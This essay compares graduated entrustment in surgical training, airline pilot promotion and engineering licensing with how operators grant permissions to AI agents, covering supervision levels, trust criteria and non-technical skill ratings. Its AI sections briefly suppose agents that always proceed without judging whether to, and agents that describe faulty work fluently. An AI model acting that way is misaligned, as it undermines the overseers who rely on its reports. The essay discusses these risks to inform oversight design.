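# Graduated entrustment in medicine, aviation and engineering as a model for AI agent permissions

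## Authority granted in steps, and the question it raises for AI agents

Graduated entrustment is the practice of letting a person do more without supervision, in steps, as evidence of their competence builds up. Medicine, commercial aviation and engineering all grant full authority this way, and all three can withdraw it. Each decision to loosen supervision is an entrustment, in which someone lets a person do a defined piece of work with less oversight and accepts the risk. Organisations now make a comparable decision about AI agents, which are software that can run code, send messages and change records. They have to decide which of these actions an agent may take before a person has reviewed them.

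### One resident, a wound and an operation

A resident is a doctor who has finished medical school and is training in a specialty under fully qualified physicians, called attendings. In the general surgery programme at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a first-year resident repairs lacerations with a supervisor present until the programme judges the resident competent. After that, the supervisor may leave but must stay immediately available. UCSF's *Resident Supervision Guidelines* apply the same rule to stitches and staples. A resident in any year who thinks a patient needs an operation must make sure that an attending knows. If the operation goes ahead, an attending supervises its key portions in person.

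US payment rules make a similar distinction. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physician fee schedule payment for services of teaching physicians* (2011), a surgeon who bills Medicare, the federal insurance programme, for an operation involving a resident must be present for all critical portions, but not while the resident opens and closes the surgical field. Pathology has a similar division. *Barriers to achieving graduated responsibility*, a survey with 32 responses from residency programmes, found that almost all let senior residents examine and prepare specimens with review only afterwards, but none let residents issue the final report without prior review.

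The wound and the operation illustrate the difference between ability, permission and accountability. Ability is what the resident can do. Permission is what the programme allows the resident to do without someone watching, and it can lag well behind ability. A fifth-year resident at UCSF still needs a supervisor present for a lumbar puncture, even after doing many. Accountability is responsibility for the outcome. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits US residencies, puts the attending ultimately in charge of the patient's care, though every physician involved shares responsibility. ACGME's *Program Requirements for Graduate Medical Education in General Surgery including FAQs* (2026) also oblige residents to know the limits of their own authority, so a resident who sutures well but does not know when to call a supervisor falls short.

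### Skill and judgment

Technical skill is the ability to carry out a task correctly once it is clear that the task should be done. Judgment is the ability to notice what matters, decide whether to act, stop or ask, and know one's own limits. The American Board of Surgery, which certifies US surgeons, separates the two in its description of how a resident learns to treat an abdominal wall hernia. It places closing a superficial wound at the lowest of four levels. It treats determining whether the patient should have surgery as a separate function, based on the history, examination, scans and risks. A resident at the third level "can do a basic operation but will not recognize abnormalities". The resident anticipates a difficult case and asks for help as needed only at the fourth level.

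Each profession has cases in which skilled practitioners made errors of judgment. A surgical team treating a cyst on one ovary removed that ovary before checking the other, which had detached earlier without anyone diagnosing it. The patient went into menopause. *Unplanned adnexectomy for ovarian cystadenoma with undiagnosed autoamputation of the contralateral ovary* treats the order of steps as the error. The report also suggests that the resident might have avoided the problem by reaching the cyst from the opposite side, so the case involves technique as well as judgment.

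In December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. The crew had the aircraft under control throughout, but the captain did not act in time on the falling fuel level or his colleagues' remarks about it. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

An older example from engineering is the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 75 workers. Theodore Cooper, among the most eminent bridge engineers in North America, had learned that the steel weighed far more than the design calculations assumed, but he accepted the higher stresses and let the work continue. A Canadian royal commission blamed errors of judgment by Cooper and the designer. It ruled out a lack of ordinary professional knowledge, but added that the problem had exceeded the two men's ability. In real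 accidents, skill and judgment are seldom as easy to separate as they are in the definitions.

Surgeons also disagree about how much harm comes from poor judgment and how much from poor technique. *The role of teamwork and non-technical skills for improving emergency surgical outcomes*, a review, attributes most surgical complications to poor judgment and weak non-technical skills, such as situation awareness, decision making, teamwork and leadership. *Teaching Medical Procedural Skills for Performance* cites a US study of malpractice claims in which technical errors accounted for 133 of 258 claims involving serious injury. Malpractice claims may overrepresent technical errors, since a slip of the hand may be easier to prove than a bad decision, but the figure is high enough to show that technique is not a solved problem. Judgment should therefore be assessed in addition to technical skill.

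### The three ladders

In the United States, medical graduates who train in general surgery spend 60 months as residents. ACGME requires programmes to use three levels of supervision: direct, with the supervisor physically present; indirect, with the supervisor elsewhere but immediately available; and oversight, with review after the care is complete. Surgical educators divide the work into entrustable professional activities, which a programme can hand to a trainee who has shown competence in them. Residents gain independence at different speeds on different activities. *The Path to Independence* (Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues, 2026) analysed supervisors' ratings of 9,966 residents from July 2023 to July 2025. For appendicitis operations, 65.3 per cent of third-year residents averaged a rating of indirect supervision or better. For colon disease and inguinal hernia, a majority reached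 that level only in the fourth year. At the end of training, the surgeon becomes an attending, who practises without supervision and supervises others.

An airline pilot usually starts as a first officer, the second in command. They train in a simulator for one type of aircraft, fly passengers beside a training captain, and then fly with ordinary captains for years. The two pilots commonly take turns at the controls, so a first officer promoted to captain does much the same flying as before but now has the final say on whether to depart, divert or land. Captains must meet separate experience requirements and pass separate checks, and airlines test their ability to command as well as to fly.

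In the United States, an engineering graduate who passes a first examination can become an engineer-in-training. After working under licensed engineers, typically for four years, the trainee takes a second examination and applies to a state board for a licence. Licensed engineers may seal drawings and reports that go to the public or to a regulator, but only if they had responsible charge of the work, meaning they directly controlled and personally supervised it.

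The systems for granting authority in medicine, aviation and engineering each have a defined unit of work, a period of supervised practice, an assessor, a formal grant of authority and a way to revoke it.

| | Medicine | Aviation | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A procedure or a type of patient problem | A seat (first officer or captain) on one aircraft type | Engineering work within the licence holder's field of competence |
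| Supervised practice | Residency | Passenger flights beside a training captain | Years of work under licensed engineers |
| Assessor | Programme director, advised by a faculty committee | Examiner or check pilot | State board, using examinations and references |
| Formal grant | Sign-off on a procedure; later, hospital privileges | Licence, type rating, appointment as captain | Licence |
| Way to revoke | Removal from patient care; loss of privileges or licence | Removal from flying after a failed check; loss of licence | Suspension or loss of licence |

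The *Surgical Resident Physician Supervision Policy* at Cottage Health, a hospital in Santa Barbara, requires first-year residents to keep a logbook for each competency, including the repair of surgical incisions. When a resident has logged the required number of cases, the programme director reviews the book and the resident sits an oral examination. The director then either assigns more cases or signs off the competency in the hospital's electronic record, where any employee can look it up. Residents can also lose authority for poor judgment, even when their technique is good. UCSF may take them off patient care if they exceed their level of responsibility or fail to pass on significant problems to the attending.

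Much of the professions' assessment of judgment happens during shared work, outside formal sign-offs, and leaves no record that another institution could copy. *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* describes ordinary care as a series of mostly tacit decisions by the attending about how far to trust a resident's contribution, from recording allergies to choosing a treatment.

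### What an AI agent is, and how it gets permissions

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted to turn an input, such as a written request, into an output. A model version is one particular set of weights. Developers often replace versions, and a new one may behave differently on the same request. A model by itself only produces output. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, turns it into an agent by supplying instructions and memory, offering a list of tools, and running a control loop. In that loop, the model outputs a request to use a tool, for instance to delete a file, and the scaffold carries out the request and returns the result. The cycle repeats until the task is finished. Because an agent is the combination of a model and a scaffold, the same model version in a different scaffold, with different tools, is a different agent.

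A permission is what the agent may do without a person's approval. Operators usually enforce it between the model's request for an action and the scaffold's execution of that request. They choose among three broad settings. With read-only access, the agent can open files or records but cannot change them. With an ask-first setting, the scaffold displays each proposed action and waits for a person to approve it. With permission to act alone, the agent proceeds at once, and people may review a log later. Operators can vary the setting by activity, much as a residency programme varies a trainee's autonomy by procedure. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) proposes a design in which a sales agent has full autonomy to assess whether a caller is a promising customer but, on the same call, may only draft contract terms.

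Operators can also enforce a limit outside the scaffold by withholding the password or key that an action needs. Even a highly capable agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests a system that works out the minimum set of credentials for each task when the task arrives. Users can also grant more permission than they realise when they install "skills", which are packages of written instructions and settings for agents and are unrelated to technical skill in the sense above. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) points out that installing one authorises a range of possible actions, because the agent may act differently on each run, and that the authorisation lasts until the user removes the package.

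The distinction between ability and permission applies fairly easily to machines. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, a company preprint on robots that has not been peer reviewed, define capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting: the place, the people it serves and the oversight available. The same robot can have wide authority in a warehouse and little in a care home. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) similarly treats an agent's autonomy as a bounded permission that people can revoke, and has software outside the agent decide whether a proposed clinical step may proceed. Accountability is harder to apply to an agent because it has no licence to lose, so the people and organisations that build, deploy and approve it have to answer for what it does.

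Users today do not usually set AI agents' permissions through anything like a medical residency. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that their permission decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, the task and the environment. How closely they then watched the agent varied with their trust in it and with time pressure and fatigue.

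### Task skill or assessed judgment

Should an agent's permissions widen as its measured task skill rises, or only when someone has assessed its judgment? Suppose an agent completes nearly every database update in a test suite, and its operator wants to stop approving each one. The operator knows from the tests that the agent can carry out an update when one is appropriate, but may have learned nothing about what it does when a request names the live customer database by mistake, or when the last backup has failed and it should stop and ask.

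An agent can be skilled at a task but poor at judging whether to do it. Most tests of task skill don't measure that judgment, because the test's designer has already decided that the task is worth doing, that the instructions are legitimate and that the agent is the right one to carry them out. An agent that always proceeds can therefore score very well. Eide and Holt describe a case in which a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin. Better skill at fetching and handing over objects would help the robot deliver it more efficiently, but the right response is to decline, alert the nursing staff and record the exchange, without upsetting the resident.

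*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an agent may be able and permitted to do a task, yet unable to judge whether another agent is competent or trustworthy enough to take it over. The paper suggests that such an agent may need an outside verifier to approve the transfer. A surgical programme faces the same problem when it lets senior residents supervise junior ones, because operating well and knowing how much to leave to someone else are different skills.

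Most routine tasks give an agent no occasion to refuse or to ask, so a long record of successful work can be almost entirely evidence of skill. It may show little about whether the agent will refuse or ask when it should. Eide and Holt argue that more autonomy should require more evidence, because a system that acts unobserved for long periods can do more damage through its own errors before anyone intervenes.

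Relying on task skill still has a serious case behind it, because skill is much easier to measure and overlaps with judgment. An agent that regularly overlooks a wrong file name will fail many ordinary tasks too. Requiring human approval until someone devises a convincing test of judgment also has a drawback, since tired reviewers watch less closely. Tight credentials partly solve the problem by limiting the damage from bad judgment without anyone having to measure it. Some risk remains, because an agent that needs write access to correct one customer's address can use the same access to replace the right address with a wrong one.

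## Entrustable professional activities in medical training

Olle ten Cate, an education researcher at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands, proposed entrustable professional activities (EPAs) in 2005. Medical educators were then assessing trainees against long lists of competencies, such as medical knowledge and interpersonal skills, but supervisors could not tell from those lists whether to let a trainee work alone. An EPA is a piece of clinical work, and the assessor decides how much supervision a trainee needs for it. Specialty programmes and medical schools in several countries have since adopted the idea, though practical use has lagged behind published proposals.

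### Why lists of competencies fell short

By 2006, Canada, the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had introduced competency frameworks. *Trust, competence, and the supervisor's role in postgraduate training* (ten Cate, 2006) questioned whether tests of competence were enough. Ten Cate imagined two residents on night duty, each facing a critical emergency. One had scored an A in examinations of knowledge, applied knowledge and practical skill, and the other had scored a B. He argued that the decision to trust a trainee with a critically ill patient draws on much more than such grades. A doctor must also be willing to use what they know, which traditional assessments do not easily capture.

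Other critics objected to breaking medical competence into parts at all, arguing that it is more than the sum of separate competencies. Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues (2017) recount this objection in *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*. EPAs let a supervisor assess several competencies together during one piece of real work.

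*The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) distinguishes competencies, which describe a person, from entrustable professional activities (EPAs), which describe work. A surgeon's competencies include manual skill and the ability to discuss an operation with a patient. Removing gallbladders is an EPA that requires both, along with decision making. Listing gallbladder removal as a competency doesn't specify which abilities the surgeon needs, while a framework that lists only abilities leaves out which work the surgeon may do alone.

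To count as an EPA, a task must contribute to patient care in a way that, in ten Cate and Taylor's words, "does not have to be checked again". A student nurse who takes a temperature and records it, with nobody double-checking, has carried out a very small EPA. If a supervisor always reviews a medical student's ranking of possible diagnoses before anyone acts on it, the ranking is a useful exercise but not an EPA. By the same test, an AI agent has not been entrusted with anything while a person checks every action it proposes.

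### The written description

A title such as "lumbar puncture" doesn't fully describe the activity, so ten Cate and Taylor recommend a written description with eight fields. The table below gives an example for lumbar puncture in a child, in which a doctor passes a needle between two vertebrae in the lower back to collect spinal fluid, often to test for meningitis. The entries are illustrative, not a hospital's policy.

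| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Performing lumbar punctures in children |
| Specification and limitations | Includes deciding whether the puncture is safe, explaining it to the parents, inserting the needle, sending the samples and checking the child afterwards. Excludes newborns and children with spinal abnormalities. |
| Risks in case of failure | Bleeding, infection, a delayed diagnosis, distress to the child; in rare cases fatal pressure on the brainstem |
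| Most relevant competency domains | Medical expertise, communication, professionalism |
| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | Anatomy; reasons not to proceed; a passed skills test; a minimum number of supervised punctures; readiness to stop and call for help |
| Sources of evidence | Observation by several supervisors, case discussions, review of records |
| Expected supervision level | Supervisor in the room in the first year, nearby in the second, absent by the end of training |
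| Expiry | One year without performing the procedure |

The title of an entrustable professional activity should read like a line in a job description. Ten Cate and Taylor prefer the plural because a formal entrustment decision covers future patients as well as the current one. They also advise against including alternatives in a title, because if a trainee is entrusted with "give or receive a patient handover", colleagues cannot tell which of the two the trainee may do alone.

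The specification and limitations work like the inclusion and exclusion criteria of a clinical trial. They also determine how much judgment the EPA covers. In the table, the resident decides whether the puncture is safe, so anyone who signs off the activity also vouches for that decision. If the programme had left the decision out, it could sign off a resident who performs punctures well but has never had to decide against one.

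An EPA earned in one hospital should count in comparable ones, but a change of setting can still require closer supervision. ten Cate and Taylor describe an obstetrics resident who has earned the right to handle complex deliveries unsupervised at a general hospital. If the resident moves to a referral centre that treats only highly complex patients, they may need a supervisor in the room or nearby for a while.

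The field for risks was added to the format later. Assessors tend to focus on what a decision will mean for the trainee and overlook future patients. When they lack enough evidence to fail a struggling trainee, they often promote the trainee by default. Listing possible harms brings patients back into the discussion. In ten Cate and Taylor's example for cataract surgery, the risks range from retinal detachment to the patient's anxiety and needless expense.

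The competency domains link the EPA to the framework the programme must use, and the next field lists what those domains require of the trainee. A programme can test knowledge and skill on a set date, but attitudes are harder to assess that way. It can also require a minimum number of procedures before it considers a trainee for less supervision, though reaching that number does not prove that the trainee is skilled.

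Entrustment can have an expiry date because unused skills fade. Directors of surgical programmes, for example, perceive a marked decline in the skills of residents who return from one to three years of research. Ten Cate and Taylor compare the training programme to a car dealer who guarantees a new car for a certain number of years or miles. A doctor whose entrustment has lapsed can drop the activity or work under supervision until others trust them again. The programme cannot enforce the expiry date after graduation, so enforcement falls to hospitals and regulators.

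### The five supervision levels

EPAs exist so that faculty can decide how much supervision a trainee requires, as ten Cate (2013) puts it in *Nuts and Bolts of Entrustable Professional Activities*. The standard scale has five levels:

1. The trainee may watch but not carry out the activity.
2. The trainee may carry it out with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee may carry it out with the supervisor outside the room but quickly available.
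4. The trainee may work unsupervised.
5. The trainee may supervise more junior trainees.

Levels 2 to 4 correspond roughly to the direct supervision, indirect supervision and oversight that ACGME requires US residencies to use.

At level 1, for example, a paediatric resident learning lumbar puncture watches an attending position a feverish two-year-old and insert the needle. At level 2, she does the procedure herself while the attending stands beside her. If she misses a sign of raised pressure in the child's skull, which can make the puncture dangerous, the attending can stop her before the needle goes in.

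At level 3, the attending is down the corridor. The resident examines the child, decides the puncture is safe and performs it. The attending may check her findings afterwards, but will probably not learn of a warning sign in time unless the resident notices it and calls. At level 4, she works through the night and reports in the morning. If a drowsy child arrives with a fever and a stiff neck, she has to decide whether the drowsiness is a reason to delay the puncture and start antibiotics first. At level 5, she supervises a first-year resident and has to judge when a hint is enough and when to take over the needle.

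A trainee's needle technique may barely change between levels 2 and 4, but her responsibility for catching her own errors of judgment grows a great deal. Most of that increase comes at level 3, when the supervisor leaves the room. Good technique under direct supervision is therefore not enough to show that she is ready for level 3.

Residents who supervise others can trust them too much or too little. For *How supervisor trust affects early residents' learning and patient care*, Gin, Tsoi and colleagues (2021) asked 21 paediatric residents about their first year on the wards under more senior residents. Each described one case in which the senior resident seemed to trust them too little, one too much and one about the right amount. The interviews don't measure how common each error is, because the researchers asked every resident for all three kinds of case.

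A trainee has a separate entrustment level for each EPA. In an example portfolio from ten Cate and Taylor, a trainee named Jones starts the third year already supervising others on one activity but still needing a supervisor in the room for another. The final level can also differ between programmes. UCSF's rule for surgical residents, for instance, stops at level 2 for lumbar puncture.

### Decisions at the bedside and in committee

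Supervisors make ad hoc entrustment decisions many times a day, each covering one patient on one occasion. An attending might tell a resident to admit a patient alone and, if the patient is stable, wait until morning to discuss the case. The attending considers what they know of the resident, how sick the patient seems, how urgent the work is and who else is free. In an example from Holzhausen and colleagues, a supervisor might let a senior medical student take a history alone from a 29-year-old woman with a cough, and judge the result from the student's report. The supervisor might reconsider if the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain.

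A summative entrustment decision works like a credential, allowing the resident to see all future patients of this kind with less supervision. Jonker, Klasen and colleagues (2024), in *Entrustment with health care tasks*, describe it as a team's decision to formally give the trainee more autonomy within rules and regulations. Some programmes issue a certificate or digital badge. The full title of *Entrustment as Assessment* refers to the ability, the right and the duty to act, so a trainee who has earned an EPA can also expect colleagues to call on them to perform it.

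The two kinds of decision are based on different levels of trust. *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes presumptive trust, based on credentials alone, from initial trust, based on first impressions, and grounded trust, based on accumulated evidence. A supervisor who meets a resident at the start of a night shift may have only the credentials and a first impression to go on, but a committee should have grounded trust before it makes a summative decision.

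Committees draw their evidence from watching the trainee work, discussing cases with the trainee, and reviewing results such as record entries and discharge letters. Written examinations and simulator tests can add to this evidence, but ten Cate and Taylor hold that they cannot replace assessment in the workplace. They recommend a structured case discussion in which the supervisor checks whether the trainee knows what to do, has the background knowledge and understands the risks. The supervisor also asks how the trainee would handle an unusual patient or a complication, and tests the trainee's judgment by asking, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?"

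No general rule determines how much evidence is enough. For most of the smaller activities within an EPA, Utrecht's medical school requires two recent satisfactory discussions and two recent satisfactory brief observations. "Satisfactory" means that the teacher would be happy to put the student under indirect supervision. Four assessments are a small sample, though a supervisor stays nearby while the student does the activity. Removing supervision entirely requires more observations, by more assessors and across a representative range of patients.

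Training programmes have used 140 supervised colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a flexible camera) as a rule of thumb for independence. But in one study that ten Cate and Taylor cite, it took 500 before every trainee reached a 90 per cent success rate. A threshold that suits a typical trainee can therefore be much too low for a slow one. Ten Cate and Taylor also warn committees against treating any count as a formula, because they have seen such calculations lead to worse decisions.

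### What supervisors look for besides ability

The most influential study of trust in trainees is *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (2008), by Tara Kennedy and colleagues. They observed 88 members of teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine for a total of 216 hours, briefly interviewed 65 participants, and then conducted 36 in-depth interviews using video scenes to prompt discussion. Supervisors considered four things when deciding whether a trainee could work independently: knowledge and skill, awareness of limitations, truthfulness and conscientiousness.

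Kennedy and colleagues also found that supervisors used trainees' language as evidence of their trustworthiness. This is understandable when a supervisor hears about a patient by telephone, but a trainee can report fluently without having examined the patient carefully. Language would be even weaker evidence of an AI agent's trustworthiness, because agents can describe faulty work fluently and confidently.

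Ten Cate built on these four conditions in later lists. A 2016 version consisted of ability, integrity, reliability and humility. In 2020 ten Cate and Chen drew on further empirical studies and added agency, which means noticing that something needs doing and acting on it, even when it falls outside one's strict duties. They called the new list A RICH, for agency, reliability, integrity, capability and humility.

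The lists overlap with an older model from organisational psychology. In 1995 Roger Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They traced trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. The last column of the table below classifies each condition as skill, judgment or, for traits that are neither, character.

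| Condition | Mayer's model, 1995 | Kennedy's study, 2008 | A RICH, 2020 | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can do the work | Ability | Knowledge and skill | Capability | Skill |
| Knows own limits and asks for help | Absent | Discernment of limitations | Humility | Judgment |
| Notices what needs doing and acts | Absent | Absent | Agency | Judgment |
| Tells the truth | Part of integrity | Truthfulness | Integrity | Character |
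| Does what they should, consistently | Part of integrity | Conscientiousness | Reliability | Character |
| Means well | Benevolence | Absent | Spread over reliability, integrity and humility | Character |

Only one row mainly concerns skill, and even there capability in A RICH includes more than technique. A capable trainee must perform the task in a variety of contexts, with a reasonable view of the whole clinical situation. The categories overlap, since asking for help takes honesty as well as self-knowledge. Still, most of the conditions medical educators set for reducing supervision concern judgment and character.

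Gin and colleagues identify humility as the condition that distinguishes trust in trainees from trust in general. A clinical supervisor can usually step in after the work has begun, which is not possible in many other relationships, but depends on the trainee to recognise a problem and call for help. A person supervising an AI agent would depend on it in the same way if it could act alone on routine work but had to ask about anything unusual.

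It is also hard to rely on trainees to ask for help, because the supervisor who answers may later grade them. In a second article, *Preserving professional credibility*, Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009) investigated what influences trainees' decisions about whether to ask a supervisor for support. The title suggests that trainees consider their own standing as well as the patient. A programme that marks residents down for calling too often may discourage them from calling when they need help.

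The lists are limited because they come largely from research on what supervisors consider, and supervisors could consistently look for a trait that does little to keep patients safe. Showing that ratings of behaviour predict results for patients requires separate evidence.

### How supervisors decide in practice

If supervisors trust trainees partly for reasons other than skill, their ratings of trust and skill should agree only partly. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* (Basehore, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two ratings for 353 third-year medical students, using 4,217 evaluation forms from seven clinical rotations between June 2017 and June 2019. Preceptors, the clinicians who supervised the students, rated each student's skills and indicated how much supervision the student would need with the next patient. The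 analysis included only preceptors who had watched the student at work and felt able to judge.

The preceptors used a scale for students that differs from the standard one. At level 1, the preceptor did not trust the student to perform the activity. Level 2 meant direct supervision. Levels 3 and 4 meant indirect supervision, with the preceptor double-checking all findings at level 3 and only the key ones at level 4. Level 5 meant no supervision.

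Averaged over all rotations, the correlations between trust and skill ratings were between 0.70 and 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Within single rotations they were often weaker, ranging from 0.39 for written documentation in obstetrics and gynaecology to 0.75 for diagnostic tests in family medicine. These figures may overstate the connection, because the same preceptor gave both ratings on the same form and a good general impression could have raised both.

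Entrustment and skill ratings agreed best at the ends of the entrustment scale and were much less clearly related in the middle. Between 83.1 and 93.6 per cent of students at level 5 had a skill rating in the top category, depending on the activity. Among students at level 3 for written documentation, 55.5 per cent were rated competent or approaching competent in skill, but 41.4 per cent were rated advanced or approaching advanced. Preceptors chose level 3 or 4 in 67.7 to 73.5 per cent of entrustment decisions, so the levels they used most were the least reliable guide to a student's skill.

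The mismatch may have arisen because preceptors held back skilled students who seemed careless or overconfident, as the theory of trust would predict, or because they found the middle levels hard to tell apart. Basehore and colleagues could not separate these explanations because their analysis linked entrustment to eight clinical skills and did not include honesty or willingness to ask for help.

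Supervisors also disagree with one another. Sterkenburg, Barach and colleagues (2010), in *When Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?*, surveyed attending and resident anaesthetists in Utrecht between March and September 2008 about when attendings should entrust residents with each of six critical tasks. The answers varied widely, and differences between workplaces cannot explain the variation because the tasks and the hospital were the same. A resident's freedom in the operating theatre could therefore depend heavily on who was supervising that day.

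Part of the disagreement comes from what supervisors mean by trust. *How clinical supervisors develop trust in their trainees* reports interviews with 43 internal medicine supervisors at two institutions. Some described trust in terms of the resident's competence and leadership, others in terms of how much supervision they themselves needed to provide. Supervisors' styles also differ. *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process* (Cianciolo and Kegg, 2013) describes a "teacher" style, in which the supervisor uses questions to draw the trainee's attention to a missed step. A supervisor probably switches styles depending on the trainee and the situation. Two residents at the same nominal level may therefore get quite different amounts of help.

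Entrustment also depends on the patient and the setting. In focus groups for *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*, doctors and residents named the severity of the patient's illness as one factor in how much freedom a resident gets. This is sensible because the same mistake does more harm to a sicker patient. It also means that a resident who handled only mild cases alone may have been just as capable as a colleague who handled severe ones.

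Holzhausen and colleagues explain these findings by distinguishing the intention to trust from the act of entrusting. A supervisor forms an intention from what they know of the trainee and from their own general readiness to trust. They then weigh it against the risk of the case and choose a level of supervision. The act can depart from the intention in either direction. A supervisor may give an urgent task to an inexperienced trainee because nobody else is available, or hold back an experienced one after earlier decisions turned out badly. The form in Basehore's study recorded what preceptors intended to do with the next patient, but not what they then did.

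A problem arises when a programme treats a record of how closely a resident was supervised as a measure of the resident's competence. *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* examined how an attending's impression of a resident translates into the support the attending gives, which nobody fully understood. The researchers followed ten pairs of attendings and senior residents on hospital wards and interviewed them.

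These influences persist even with formal sign-off. Dutch programmes in obstetrics and gynaecology have had formal entrustment for more than ten years. In theory, their supervisors check whether a task belongs to an activity already entrusted to the resident. *Formal Versus Informal Judgments* notes that in practice, trust for an unsupervised task also depends on the resident's personal characteristics, the supervisor's teaching style and the context. Supervisors often leave these factors out of their written assessments, so a committee later reviewing the file may not see why they trusted one resident sooner than another.

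Holzhausen and colleagues observe that ad hoc entrustment often follows the needs of the clinical service, although their article presents a conceptual model and doesn't count such decisions. *Barriers to achieving graduated responsibility* provides some indirect evidence from a survey of pathology residencies. In laboratory medicine, residents were more likely to reach the highest level of independence on tasks that regulators require or that may come up after hours, such as reporting critical test results to the clinical team. Those tasks may be easier to hand over, but a hospital also needs someone to do them at night. A record of what a resident has done alone can therefore reflect the staffing of the shift as well as the resident's ability.

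## Rating judgment apart from technical skill

Supervisors often leave their reasons for trusting someone out of written assessments. Airlines and hospitals have tried to record those reasons with behavioural marker systems, which list good and poor behaviours for each non-technical skill and include a rating scale. A rater watches someone at work, notes what the person says and does, and scores those skills separately from technique. The best-known systems are NOTECHS for airline pilots, Anaesthetists' Non-Technical Skills (ANTS) and Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS).

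### What the systems rate

In the mid-1990s, Europe's aviation authorities wanted one method that any airline could use to assess pilots' crew resource management (CRM), meaning how well pilots use the people and information available to them. Researchers reviewed airlines' existing systems and found that some were too complex, some fitted only one airline, and some rated whole crews. They therefore designed NOTECHS, which rates pilots individually. *Development of the NOTECHS (non-technical skills) system for assessing pilots' CRM skills* (Flin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) defines non-technical skills as thinking and social skills that do not directly concern aircraft control, system management or standard procedures. The medical systems have similar categories.

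| NOTECHS (pilots) | ANTS (anaesthetists) | NOTSS (surgeons) |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Situation awareness | Situation awareness |
| Decision making | Decision making | Decision making |
| Co-operation | Team working | Communication and teamwork |
| Leadership and managerial skills | Task management | Leadership |

Each category is divided into elements, and NOTECHS has 15 in total while NOTSS has 12. Situation awareness in NOTECHS, for example, covers the aircraft's systems, the environment outside and the time available. The captain of United Airlines Flight 173, who did not act in time on the falling fuel level, would presumably have scored badly on awareness of systems and time.

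Each element has examples of good and poor behaviour. The table below gives examples for one element of decision making, "implementing and reviewing decisions", adapted from the University of Aberdeen's *The Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS) System Handbook v1.2*.

| Good behaviour | Poor behaviour |
|---|---|
| Reconsiders the plan when the patient's condition changes | Does not review the effect of their own actions |
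| Recognises that plan A is failing and moves to plan B | Continues with plan A when a poor result is predictable |
| Calls for assistance if required | Makes the same error repeatedly |
| Keeps the team informed of progress | Rushes because time seems short |

Other NOTSS elements concern knowing when to stop. The handbook lists operating beyond one's level of experience as poor behaviour and stopping when the anaesthetist asks as good behaviour.

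NOTECHS raters infer how pilots make decisions from what they say and do, since they cannot observe the thinking directly. If two pilots discuss which airport to divert to, the rater can tell they have considered more than one option. A pilot who thinks well but says nothing may get little credit. Flin and colleagues accept this because crew resource management requires pilots to share their thinking anyway. They left out a category for coping with stress and fatigue because an observer can seldom detect either except in extreme cases.

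### How a rater scores an operation or a flight

A NOTSS rater watches the operation while the surgeon is scrubbed and gloved, then scores each element and category from 1 to 4. A score of 4 means consistently high performance that made the patient safer, 3 is satisfactory, 2 is a cause for concern, and 1 means the surgeon endangered the patient or could have done so. The Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh's *The Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS) System Handbook v2.0* lets raters mark an element "not applicable" only if the operation did not require that skill. If the skill was required and the surgeon did not show it, the score is 1.

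Suppose a trainee is removing a gallbladder and finds that scar tissue hides the duct she has to cut. If she says so, explains the alternatives and asks the consultant to look before she cuts anything, the rater has evidence for a 3 or a 4 in decision making. If she keeps cutting, hoping the duct will appear, she earns a 1, even if she happens to avoid damaging it. If the duct is in plain view from the start, the operation provides little evidence of how she handles uncertainty.

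A NOTECHS examiner rates each pilot on a five-point scale from "very poor" to "very good" and then decides whether the pilot's non-technical skills were acceptable overall. The examiner can fail a pilot on these skills only if the pilot compromised flight safety, or could have, and the examiner identifies a related technical consequence. Poor manner alone is not enough. A captain who lets a passenger problem distract him while the aircraft flies through its assigned altitude meets this condition, but one who ignores his first officer's suggestions on an uneventful flight probably does not. The examiner must usually see the behaviour more than once, and must explain in writing how it affected safety or could have done so.

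The rule protects pilots from examiners who dislike their style, but a pilot with poor judgment may pass because nothing went wrong during the check. UK Civil Aviation Authority training slides partly address this problem. They repeat that poor CRM alone should not fail a pilot, but add that the examiner should not record a satisfactory check unless the pilot's CRM meets the airline's standard. The authority's current guidance, *AMC1 ORO.FC.115 Crew resource management (CRM) training*, tells operators to have a procedure for pilots who fall short, including further training. It also tells assessors to include in their assessments behaviour that unacceptably reduces the safety margin, which appears to cover a risky decision that happened to end well.

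NOTSS has a more limited official role. Its 2019 handbook still advises against using it for formal pass-or-fail assessment, although many training programmes now include NOTSS ratings in some form.

### How far raters agree

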